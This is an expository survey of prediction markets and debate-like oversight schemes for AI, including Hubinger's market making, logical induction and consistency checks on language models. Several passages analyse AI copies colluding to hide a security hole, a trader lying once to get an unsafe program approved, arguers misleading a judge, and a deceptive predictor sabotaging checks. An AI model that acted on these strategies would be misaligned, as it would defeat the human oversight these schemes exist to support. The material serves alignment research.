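Adding traders doesn't increase competition if they collude. Suppose two copies of an AI system know that a program has a security hole, and a Hanson market with b = $100 prices the hole at 10%. A copy earns about $229 by moving the price to 99%. If both try, each is equally likely to trade first, so each earns $115 on average. Suppose also that if neither trades, each gains $150 from using the hole later.

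This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A copy earns more by correcting the price, whatever the other does. It gets $229 instead of $150 if the other keeps quiet, and $115 instead of nothing if the other also corrects the price. But two copies with the same information are likely to make the same choice, and they earn $150 each if both keep quiet, compared with $115 each if both correct the price. With ten copies, correcting the price would earn each only $23 on average, so a much smaller outside benefit could keep them all quiet.

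Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents meeting their conditions can learn to cooperate in this way. Two such agents playing a game can converge to nearly any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself (here $115), even though each cares only about the reward in the current round. The theorem doesn't show that collusion is likely, but it does show that rewarding each trade in isolation doesn't rule it out.

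Collusion also undermines the remedies for traders with influence. A thousand copies with 0.1% of the wealth each may behave like one large trader, and then the price need not be close to a fixed point. Under Hudson's scheme, the payments always add up to zero, so copies that tell the same lie lose nothing. Only the prospect of gaining at another copy's expense encourages honesty. In Hudson's experiment, models trained against identical copies of themselves still became more accurate, but the training procedure treated the copy's forecast as fixed. A system that expects its copy to choose as it does has less reason to abandon a shared lie.

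Traders who can affect the outcome have another way to cooperate. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies a market in which Alice and Bob both trade and vote on the result. In one case under the quadratic rule, Alice believes there is a 75% chance that Bob favours her side. If the chance that he will trade is more than about 5%, she sets the price at 75%, which leaves him enough profit to collude with her.

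A checker can make collusion harder by using differently trained models and preventing traders from communicating. But if only copies of one model have information about the hole, the other models can't correct the price.

### A good record spent on one question

A trader might also bet honestly for years and then lie once. In the market of Kelly bettors, a trader's wealth depends only on its starting wealth and the probabilities it gave to the right answers. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and give identical reports on 1,000 settled questions. However accurate they were, they are still equally wealthy. The next question is whether a program is safe to run on a hospital's computers. It isn't, and both traders know this. One gives "safe" a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99. If they hold nearly all the wealth, the price is close to

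0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5.

If the question settles, the liar keeps 2% of its wealth, while the honest trader's wealth almost doubles. The liar can't catch up by copying the honest trader's later bets, because its wealth would stay at 1/99 of the honest trader's. The market's log loss on the question is 0.69, which is within the Kelly bound.

But that limit applies only to market losses, not to the harm from acting on a price. A liar with $10,000 loses $9,800, while a failure of the hospital's computers could cost millions of dollars or kill people. A trader that cares more about causing the failure than about its own wealth would accept that loss.

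If the hospital ran only programs priced at 95% or more, the liar would need about 96% of the wealth to get an unsafe program approved over the honest trader's objection. But a trader with just over 4% of the wealth could block a safe program by reporting 0.01.

Settling more questions doesn't help if the liar answers them all honestly. Starting wealth does matter, since a liar that starts with a hundredth of the honest trader's wealth raises the price of "safe" only from 1% to about 2%. But for every question, the full list of traders in logical induction also includes programs that lie on that question and match an accurate trader on all the others. The theorems still hold because they allow any finite number of errors. The secret test questions described earlier can catch such a trader only if it can't distinguish them from the question it is waiting to lie about.

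### Do ideal reasoners have this problem?

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor asks whether a perfect reasoner would have to worry about hostile subsystems, which she calls daemons. Her example is an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could study rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. They might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots serving the aliens' own aims.

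In her formal version, a design works if a hash function turns it into a string starting with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, so finding a working design by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, attempts. The first bit of the design determines whether it is treacherous. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one harmless, and send the treacherous one. The agent can check that it works and see that it is treacherous, but uses it anyway because it has no other working design.

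If the agent could learn everything the aliens had computed, it would find the harmless design and could ignore their advice. Taylor therefore suspected that an ideal agent would not have this problem. Logical inductors have a version of it, because some traders know facts before the market does, and the market can learn those facts only through their trades. She suggested looking for an algorithm that would take account of every fact computed while it runs. A commenter thought this was probably possible but would conflict with efficiency, since extracting what a subsystem knows might take as long as solving the original problem.

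Taylor qualified her view in a follow-up, *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*. She now expected even the most efficient agents to contain such subsystems and to use resources defending themselves, much as whales must resist cancer. This overhead could compound if subsystems have subsystems of their own. With ten levels, each adding 10% for security, the total rises by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. One commenter doubted that a well-built mind would develop such subsystems, and pointed out that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. Another thought that the overhead of defence might favour some goals over others, but was unlikely to be large enough to be an unrecoverable problem today.

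A later post, *Open question*, asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task can contain a daemon. A daemon that reasons about whether to predict well before doing so seems wasteful, since a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and always predict well. The post leaves the question open. Even if the smallest circuits are free of daemons, a logical inductor would still have hostile traders, because it runs every program on its list, including wasteful ones.

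## Markets settled by a human judge's final opinion

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed settling bets on questions that nobody can check by what a human judge believes after reading the arguments. The scheme trains one AI model, the predictor, to predict the judge's final opinion, and another, the arguer, to write arguments that change that prediction. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the arguer. Ideally, the predictor's answers already take account of every argument that could change the judge's mind.

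### How the proposal works

For a yes-or-no question, training goes through these steps:

1. The predictor reads the question and all the arguments so far. It gives a probability pₜ that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The arguer, which can put questions to the predictor, writes an argument that should change this probability as much as possible.
3. The procedure adds the argument to the text and returns to the first step, until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
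4. The judge reads everything and gives a final probability p*.

The predictor's loss in each round is

−p*·ln(pₜ) − (1 − p*)·ln(1 − pₜ).

The predictor is scored by the logarithmic scoring rule, with the judge's opinion in place of the outcome, so it does best by reporting the probability that the judge will end up with. The arguer earns |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change in probability it causes in either direction.

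Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to install, and the predictor starts at 80%. The arguer points out a function that copies user input without checking its length. The prediction falls to 30%, and the arguer earns 0.5. The arguer then points out that another part of the program checks the length beforehand. The prediction rises to 75%, and the arguer earns 0.45. No further argument makes a difference, and the judge also ends at 75%. The predictor's losses in the three rounds are 0.57, 0.99 and 0.56. It can reduce its losses on similar programs by predicting 75% from the start. The arguer then earns nothing for either argument, because the prediction already accounts for both.

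Hubinger arrived at this design by thinking about a trader who can influence the event she bets on. If the price is p and she can change the event's probability to q, a small budget B brings her an expected

B·max(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the proposal, traders bet on whether the judge will say yes, and they can change the probability of a yes by making arguments. If a contract that pays $1 for a yes is priced at 50 cents, a trader whose argument raises the probability to 80% turns $10 into $16 on average. If the price stays stable while such traders are active, none of their arguments can move the probability far from it. A stable prediction is therefore an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing all the arguments, including those nobody has yet made. In practice, this covers only the arguments that the arguer can find.

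The scheme also works for open-ended questions. The predictor gives a probability distribution over the answers the judge might write, and the arguer is rewarded with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old, a standard measure of how much they differ. The arguer may argue for any answer, whereas in AI debate the judge hears the best case for each of two answers.

### Who sets the price and who settles

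The same roles exist in logical induction, but different parties fill them.

| | Logical induction | Market making |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | An algorithm that sees the traders' orders first | A trained model that sees the arguments so far |
| Who trades | Every polynomial-time program | One trained model |
| How a trader profits | By betting against a wrong price | By changing the price |
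| What settles the bets | Proofs | The judge's opinion after reading the arguments |
| What a stable price estimates | Whether the sentence is true, if a proof can decide it | What the judge would finally believe |

When a market is settled by a human judge's final opinion, someone who argues to the judge can profit even if the market's prediction was right, by misleading the judge. In logical induction, a trader can't change whether a sentence has a proof, so it can profit from an arithmetical claim only if the price was wrong.

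The weaker party also has a different job than in logical induction, where it tests prices by trading. Here it is the judge, who settles the bets even though the predictor and the arguer may both be far more capable than she is. The scheme therefore depends on the judge reaching the right conclusion after hearing the arguments. Hubinger acknowledges that it might reach an equilibrium in which false arguments convince people more than true ones do.

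### Short-sighted arguers

Katja Grace's earlier idea, "How to buy a truth from a liar", was to pay a liar whenever their information changes your mind. According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually decided it wouldn't work because a liar who plans ahead can earn more by releasing information in small pieces. Suppose a piece of evidence would settle a question that currently stands at 50%. Releasing it all at once moves the probability by 50 points. The liar could instead release part of it, moving the probability to 75% or 25%, and then release the rest. The total movement then averages 62.5 points, because the second part sometimes reverses the effect of the first.

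Hubinger proposes training an arguer that cares only about the current round, a property he calls myopia. Such an arguer has no reason to hold back anything that pushes in its chosen direction. Debate needs a looser form of myopia, in which a debater may plan ahead within one debate but not across debates. Hubinger expects the stricter form to be easier to verify, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a system plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

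As with AI traders in an ordinary market, rewarding each round separately doesn't guarantee that the model optimizes only for that round. Hubinger would add a penalty to the training of both models, equal to the judge's estimate of the probability that the model is planning ahead. The judge would make this estimate with the predictor's help, so a predictor that was already deceptive could sabotage the check.

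### Cross-examination

To discourage lies, Hubinger attaches to each argument a copy of the arguer saved when it wrote the argument. In the next round, the arguer can question this copy or examine its internal computations.

Suppose the arguer falsely claims that the program sends passwords to a stranger, and the prediction drops from 80% to 10%. In the next round, the arguer questions the saved copy, shows that it knew the claim was false, and earns 0.7 when the prediction returns to 80%. After enough such cases, the predictor expects these lies to be exposed and stops reacting to them, so lying earns nothing.

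Cross-examination works only if the copy knew that its claim was false. It can't expose a statement that is true but misleading, or an obfuscated argument whose flaw no one can locate. It also does nothing to keep the predictor honest, and the predictor is the model that people will use.

### What the scheme could solve in theory

One commenter argued that market making is weaker than debate because the judge has to work out the answer from the arguments, while in a debate she only has to pick the better of two arguments. Suppose she needs the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can only make a claim about two numbers. Debaters can repeatedly halve the part of the list they dispute, reaching a single number after ten splits. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the arguer's claim about half the list, so she needs about 1,000 arguments.

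Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers. The judge then listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

A stable predictor must be right about every one-number list, or the arguer could change its prediction by pointing at the number. Suppose it is also right about all lists shorter than n. For a list of n numbers, the judge then accepts only an argument that cites the correct sums of its two halves, which add up to the correct total. The arguer could use that argument to change any other prediction. By induction, a stable predictor gives the right sum for a list of any length before the arguer presents any argument.

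For example, suppose the predictor gives 15 as the sum of the list 3, 5, 2, 6. The arguer points out that the predictor gives 8 for "3, 5" and 8 for "2, 6". The judge can add 8 and 8, so the prediction has to become 16.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extended this argument from sums to computer programs. The questions are now of the form "What state is the computer in after step i?", and the judge accepts an answer only if it follows in a single step from the predictor's answers about step i − 1. A calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps is too long for anyone to run, but a step number can be written in only 100 binary digits, so the judge can read any question and check any single step.

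The post measures schemes by complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. It treats the judge as a polynomial-time program that can query the models, and assumes that training makes the models optimal. A scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), raised the class for amplification, a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult that same model.

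| Class | Problems it contains | Schemes shown to access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making, amplification |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Market making with pointers |

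Pointers let the judge and the models refer to texts of any length without copying them, so the judge reads only the part she needs. All these results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be more powerful than its proof shows.

Even with these results, the judge could verify the answers only if she knew that the predictor was optimal, and no machine anyone can build will be optimal on problems that take exponential time. One commenter concluded that safety arguments about optimal models would not establish the safety of the models we can build. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over, but he took this as a reason to look for guarantees that hold for suboptimal models, not as an objection to the scheme.

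### What the judge must already trust

The inductive argument also requires the judge to rely on predictions that she can't check. This does no harm once the predictor is right about all the shorter lists, but early in training the predictor is often wrong. The arguer may then cite a wrong half-sum, and the judge will arrive at a wrong total. Training treats the judge's total as the correct answer, so the predictor learns the mistake.

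Defenders of the idea expect accuracy to spread from simple questions to complex ones. The predictor learns short lists first, the arguer can then correct the predictor's errors on slightly longer ones, and a judge who understands the process gives more weight to arguments based on simpler cases. But this requires an agreed order of complexity. Without one, two errors can support each other. In the commenter's example, the arguer justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer of 8 for 2 + 5, and justifies "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer of 2 for 8 − 5. With longer numbers, a judge could confirm that each claim follows from the other without noticing that both are false.

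Sums and computer programs have a natural order from simpler to harder, but it is much less clear which questions are simpler than "Is this drug worth its side effects?", or whether answering those questions would settle it.

Small errors also accumulate. Adding 1,024 numbers by repeatedly halving the list relies on 2,047 predictions, one for each list along the way. If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, all of them are right only about 13% of the time.

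### An arguer that gains by being unpredictable

Training might never reach a stable prediction. The same commenter gave an example in which 100 coins lie on a table, 60 of them showing heads, and the judge has to say how many are heads. Both models can see all the coins, but each argument reveals only one coin to the judge, and there are ten rounds. The judge assumes that half the hidden coins are heads, so her first estimate is 50.

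If the arguer reveals coins at random, the judge ends at about 51 on average. The predictor can't tell which coin comes next, so its prediction moves by nearly half a head in each round, and the arguer keeps earning. If the arguer always revealed the same coins, the predictor would learn to expect them and the arguer would earn nothing. The arguer therefore does better by choosing at random, and the predictor keeps changing its prediction and doesn't report 60.

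Hubinger replied that an arguer of this kind isn't short-sighted in the sense he intends. A properly short-sighted arguer responds to the predictor as it is, without considering how its own habits have shaped the predictor's training. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would lead to the truth even with such an arguer, and Hubinger's post doesn't prove that it would.

### When the judge's opinion is a poor standard

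A prediction can also be stable for bad reasons. One commenter imagined a message that tells the judge to run out of the room. She leaves and reads nothing more, so no later argument can change her answer. A subtler message might persuade her that the remaining arguments aren't worth reading.

Some questions take people far longer to think through than any training run allows. Another commenter asked what would have happened if someone had asked an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People still disagree about it after centuries of argument. A predictor trained for a fixed number of rounds would report an unfinished opinion, which might depend mostly on the judge's background. Hubinger would stop training only when predictions converge, but he couldn't say how a predictor trained on questions people settle quickly would handle one that takes them much longer. He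 presented the scheme as a good target to train towards, and thought that just scaling up the methods of the time would probably produce a deceptive model.

The judge's final opinion may also depend on the order in which she hears the arguments. Confirmation bias, the habit of giving less weight to evidence against what one already believes, causes this. Suppose a judge is at 50% on whether a program is safe, and she hears two equally strong arguments, one on each side. Each would shift an unbiased judge's odds by a factor of 9, so she would end at 50% in either order. A biased judge shifts her odds by a factor of only 3 when an argument goes against her current view. If she hears the argument for safety first, she moves to 90% and then back only to 75%. If she hears it second, she moves to 10% and then to 25%.

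A predictor can learn this habit as easily as any other fact about the judge. Its predictions would be accurate and stable, but the answer would depend on which argument the arguer chose to present first.

### A true fact that misleads

An unbiased judge can also go wrong. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, one fact raises the judge's probability for an event from 0.1 to 0.4, and a second fact lowers it to 0.2. The event might be that a program contains a security hole, where the first fact is that an automatic scanner raised a warning and the second is that such warnings usually turn out to be harmless.

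Suppose the judge pays for information by how much it improves her forecast, as far as she can tell after reading it. She measures this with the logarithmic score. After reading only the first fact, she believes 0.4 and values the improvement at

0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31.

After reading both, she believes 0.2 and values the improvement at

0.2·ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04.

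The seller therefore earns about seven times as much by leaving out the second fact. (The paper compares ln 4 with ln 2, which are the gains if the event happens. Averaging over both outcomes gives the same ranking.)

With both facts in hand, the judge would see that the first fact alone had made her forecast worse. Moving from 0.1 to 0.4 is worth

0.2·ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8·ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05

to someone who believes 0.2. But a seller who is paid on the spot has no reason to let her find this out.

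A further round of market making would bring out the second fact. If the predictor hasn't learned to expect either fact, the arguer earns 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second. It earns more for misleading the judge than for correcting her because the scheme rewards the size of the change in her opinion, whether or not the change makes her more accurate.

### Inspecting information before buying it

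Buyers of information face a related problem, because they can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. In a scheme called the Information Bazaar, a language model reads the information for the buyer and decides whether to buy it. But the model may lack context too. If the seller offers only the scanner's warning, the model sees only a warning that seems well worth buying.

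Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let the model consult the market before it decides whether to accept an offer, so that other sellers can sell it facts about that offer. The model may need advice on this second purchase too, so the process can repeat up to a fixed depth.

A buyer can make a worse choice if she loses the information she used to decide what other information to buy. Suppose she can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Sellers first offer her the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the next level, a seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If she can use this fact only to decide which of the first two facts to buy, and no longer has it when she chooses her meal, she can do no better than rice. The paper's recursive inspection protocol keeps everything bought at deeper levels available for later decisions, so she can choose the boiled legumes.

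The paper proves that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which decisions rely on purchased information. In hindsight she may still have overpaid, since some of the information she bought only helped her choose what else to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such markets, but the paper reports no test of whether it leads to better decisions.

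### Paying for what proves useful in the end

For training AI systems, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different scheme, the marginal value mechanism. Copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, send messages to the judge in turn until no copy expects to gain by adding another. Let aₙ be the option the judge would choose after reading n messages, U(aₙ) its value to her, and cₙ the cost of producing message n. The copy that sent message n receives

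Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | all the messages] − cₙ.

The judge therefore calculates every payment at the end, using everything she has read. In the scanner example, if costs are negligible, a copy that sends only the warning gets −0.05 once another copy adds the context, and that second copy gets 0.09. A copy that sends the warning and the context together gets 0.04.

The paper's theorem describes how the copies behave in equilibrium, when each does the best it can given how the later ones will respond. A message is inextensible if every reply that looks worthwhile leaves room for a counter-reply that makes the resulting exchange inextensible too. The simplest case is a message to which nobody has a worthwhile reply. According to the theorem, the first copy sends the inextensible message that looks most valuable to a judge who has read nothing else, and all the others stay silent.

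The proof relies on the unproven claim that a reply isn't worth sending if a later copy can counter it. But a later message might add a small refinement and leave the earlier reply with most of its reward.

Suppose one copy sends a message and a second copy answers it. The judge values both messages at the end, using the same information, so the two rewards add up to what a single copy would have received for sending both. The second copy wouldn't have answered if it expected to lose by it, so its reward is at least zero. The first copy's reward is therefore no more than it would have received for sending both messages itself. In the scanner example, the first copy receives −0.05, which is less than the 0.04 for sending both facts.

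The same reasoning applies to a reply to an inextensible message. If a counter-reply leads to another inextensible exchange, sending the original message and the counter-reply together must lose money, or the original message wouldn't have been inextensible. The copy that replied therefore loses money too. This repair assumes that the copies have finitely many facts to send, that any copy can combine messages, and that the costs of combined messages add up. The last two assumptions are also in the paper.

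Copies that care about their total reward could still undermine the scheme. The total is the improvement in the judge's decision, as she sees it at the end, minus the costs. It is 0.31 if every copy withholds the context and 0.04 if the context is revealed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on the possibility that one more copy will reveal the context to earn the 0.09. But copies of the same model may all make the same choice, in which case none would reveal it.

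### A right answer that costs too much to defend

The theorem also doesn't say that the judge will reach the right decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample themselves. The judge has two options, and the better one is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Suppose the options are to install a program or reject it, and she would install it if she heard nothing. The copies know three facts:

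- A reviewer found a security hole, which favours rejecting the program.
- The standard scanner found nothing, which makes the reviewer look mistaken and favours installing it.
- A long analysis explains why the scanner misses this kind of hole, which favours rejecting it after all.

Rejecting the program is the right decision. The first two facts cost almost nothing to send, say 0.1 each, but the third costs 100.

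If a copy reports the hole and no other copy replies, it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But another copy can earn 0.9 by adding the scanner's result, which leads the judge to decide that the first report misled her. The copy that sent that report then gets −1.1. A copy that sent the long analysis would win the argument but receive 1 − 100 = −99, so no copy sends it. No copy reports the hole either, since the report would go undefended, and the judge installs the program.

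Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer. The example fits this limit, since she loses 1 and the defence costs 100. Even if they prove it, the limit would be loosest where a stronger reasoner would be most useful, which is when the truth takes a lot of work to explain and an objection to it takes very little.

### Experiments with language models

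In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small working version of Hubinger's scheme as a project for an AI alignment course. It showed that openly available language models could act as predictor and arguer. Holmes hadn't yet implemented the training step, in which each model learns from its rewards, and didn't evaluate whether the scheme gives better answers.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version on 16 language models. In each run, the same model played both predictor and arguer. The predictor stated a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1, and the arguer wrote one sentence to push that number as far up or down as possible. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or once the last three were within 0.2 of each other.

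The questions came from five sets with known answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and reasoning, and two parts of ETHICS test moral intuitions and ideas of fairness. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of each model's last prediction with that of its first. The average changes, in percentage points, were as follows.

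| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The results for single models varied much more. Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 on the ETHICS commonsense questions. Of the 80 combinations of model and question set, 58 improved and 22 got worse. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. There are large exceptions, such as the biggest Llama model, which gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, the most of any model on that set.

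The gains may have little to do with the market. A model that gets up to ten attempts and hears objections in between might improve without a market, and Gho and colleagues didn't test models that reconsidered their answers without an arguer. They also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but give no detailed figures.

The stopping rule is also loose. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62 count as stable, even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

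The experiment leaves out the main parts of Hubinger's proposal. It had no separate judge, and so none weaker than the arguer. The predictor gave its own opinion of the answer instead of predicting someone else's. The paper describes no training, so neither model learned which arguments work. Gho and colleagues also instructed the arguer not to make anything up, and they say they assumed good faith on both sides. The results therefore give no indication of how well the scheme would work with an arguer that knows more than the judge and is willing to mislead her.

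## Testing language models for exploitable beliefs

Some errors can be detected before any bet is settled, because a trader could profit from them whatever the answer is. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader, for example, bought the cheaper of φ and ¬¬φ and sold the other, and needed no proof of either. Similarly, a tester can ask a language model for probabilities on several related questions and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities.

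### Mistakes that show without the right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for systems that are too strong for people to grade, as chess engines already are. Nobody can say whether Leela Chess Zero is right to give White a 60% chance of winning, but even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't affect the winning chances (provided neither side can castle). In one case, such a change moved the engine's estimate of those chances by 69%. Large failures were rare. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.5 on only 0.09% of 200,000 boards. A search for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures.

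Language models did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 1, but in 10.9% of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo was asked to decide on bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

A failed test normally proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The exception is when a forecast changes the outcome. If two copies of a model were asked separately about the bank run described earlier, one could answer 10% and the other 90%, and either answer would be right if the newspaper published it. Passing a test proves much less. Citing the logical induction paper, Fluri and colleagues say that a program can eventually find any inconsistency that is quick to verify, but they don't know whether anyone can find the important ones efficiently.

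### A guaranteed profit of one cent

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5. A trader who sold the model one share in each at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. But selling ten shares in each would make ten times the profit, so a measure of inconsistency needs a rule about how much the trader can sell.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = $1. Each of the model's answers becomes the opening price of a separate market. The trader moves the price of A to p and the price of "not A" to 1 − p, and her profit in dollars is

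ln(p/0.6) + ln(p/0.5) if A is true,

ln((1 − p)/0.4) + ln((1 − p)/0.5) if A is false.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so her guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal. That requires

p²/0.3 = (1 − p)²/0.2,

which gives p/(1 − p) = √1.5 and p ≈ 0.5505. Her profit is then about 0.0102, or one cent, whether or not A is true. With b = $100 she would sell about 20.3 shares in each claim and make $1.02. She gains 10 cents on the first pair of shares, but the gain shrinks to nothing as her sales push the prices down.

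For answers x and y to A and "not A", the guaranteed profit is

−2·ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

Errors near certainty cost more under this rule. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they guarantee the trader 5.7 cents.

### Ten checks on eight models

Paleka and colleagues tested ten such rules. Some are simple, such as giving a reworded question the same probability. Others involve conditional probabilities, such as the rule that P(A) times P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). Their base questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. They tested eight language models, most both with and without written reasoning, and asked each question separately. A set of answers failed if it guaranteed the trader a profit of at least one cent.

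OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites. The researchers tested whether consistency predicted accuracy by comparing each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The table shows correlations between average violation and Brier score, so a high number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

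| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam in the last row has nothing to do with forecasting, yet it predicted accuracy almost as well as the ten checks together. Much of the correlation may therefore mean only that better models do better on both the checks and forecasting. The conditional check predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam did. But the comparison covered at most fifteen forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

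### Removing the arbitrage

The trader's calculation also produces a consistent pair of probabilities, here 0.5505 and 0.4495. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that uses such probabilities as its answers. For each question, it generates a related question, asks the model both, and reports the price the trader would choose. It can then repeat the procedure on its adjusted answers. They tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the news questions and got the following results after four rounds.

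| Rule used for the adjustment | Average violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, then 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013, then 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Averaging over whether a related event happens | 0.015, then 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment made the model more consistent on the rule it was based on, but adjusting for negation also made the forecasts less accurate and increased violations of several other rules. The other two adjustments improved accuracy slightly. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, while large rewording errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

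Removing a guaranteed loss always improves the combined score of the two answers, but it can make one of them worse. If A happens, moving its probability from 0.6 to 0.5505 lowers the logarithmic score on A by 0.086, while the score on "not A" rises by 0.096, for a total gain of 0.010. Someone who asked only about A then has a worse forecast. If a model handles negated questions badly, the adjustment also carries some of that error into the answer to the original question.

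### Predictable changes of mind

Consistency also applies to beliefs over time. As with the detective described earlier, a reasoner whose next change of mind is predictable from its current probability should already have made that change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.) They fit a straight line

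change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

across many questions and use the slope β₁ as the score. A score of 0.1 means that a model moves up by 6 points more, on average, on questions where it starts at 80% than on those where it starts at 20%. They call this belief entrenchment, because the model's reasoning pushes it further towards the side it already favoured.

The tests covered six models on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. When a model reasoned alone, its score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. Telling the models to challenge their own beliefs hardly helped. When two copies of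 a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

On forecasting questions, accuracy was worse when scores were further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this link for the paper decisions, where the "right answer" is a noisy human judgement.

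A model that never changes its forecasts scores zero, however wrong they are, and a model whose reasoning corrects its forecasts can get a high score. For example, a model might start too cautiously, giving 60% to events that happen 80% of the time and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. If its reasoning moves these forecasts to 80% and 20%, they become well calibrated, but the model scores 2, far above any score in the experiment.

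### Training models to be consistent

Inconsistency persists in newer models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which computes the largest guaranteed profit over a set of events at once, found that coherence varies considerably between recent models. It suggests using this profit as a training signal, since the calculation is exact and doesn't require knowing how the events turned out. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar penalty that also doesn't require known answers.

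*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports an attempt to train models this way. Training against a limited trader removed the incoherence it targeted and raised accuracy on facts above that of a control model. But the training objective also included ordinary task training and a term based on the Brier score. Removing the trader's term and keeping the rest showed that the two terms had cleanly separate effects, so the better accuracy is not in itself evidence that coherence leads to truth.

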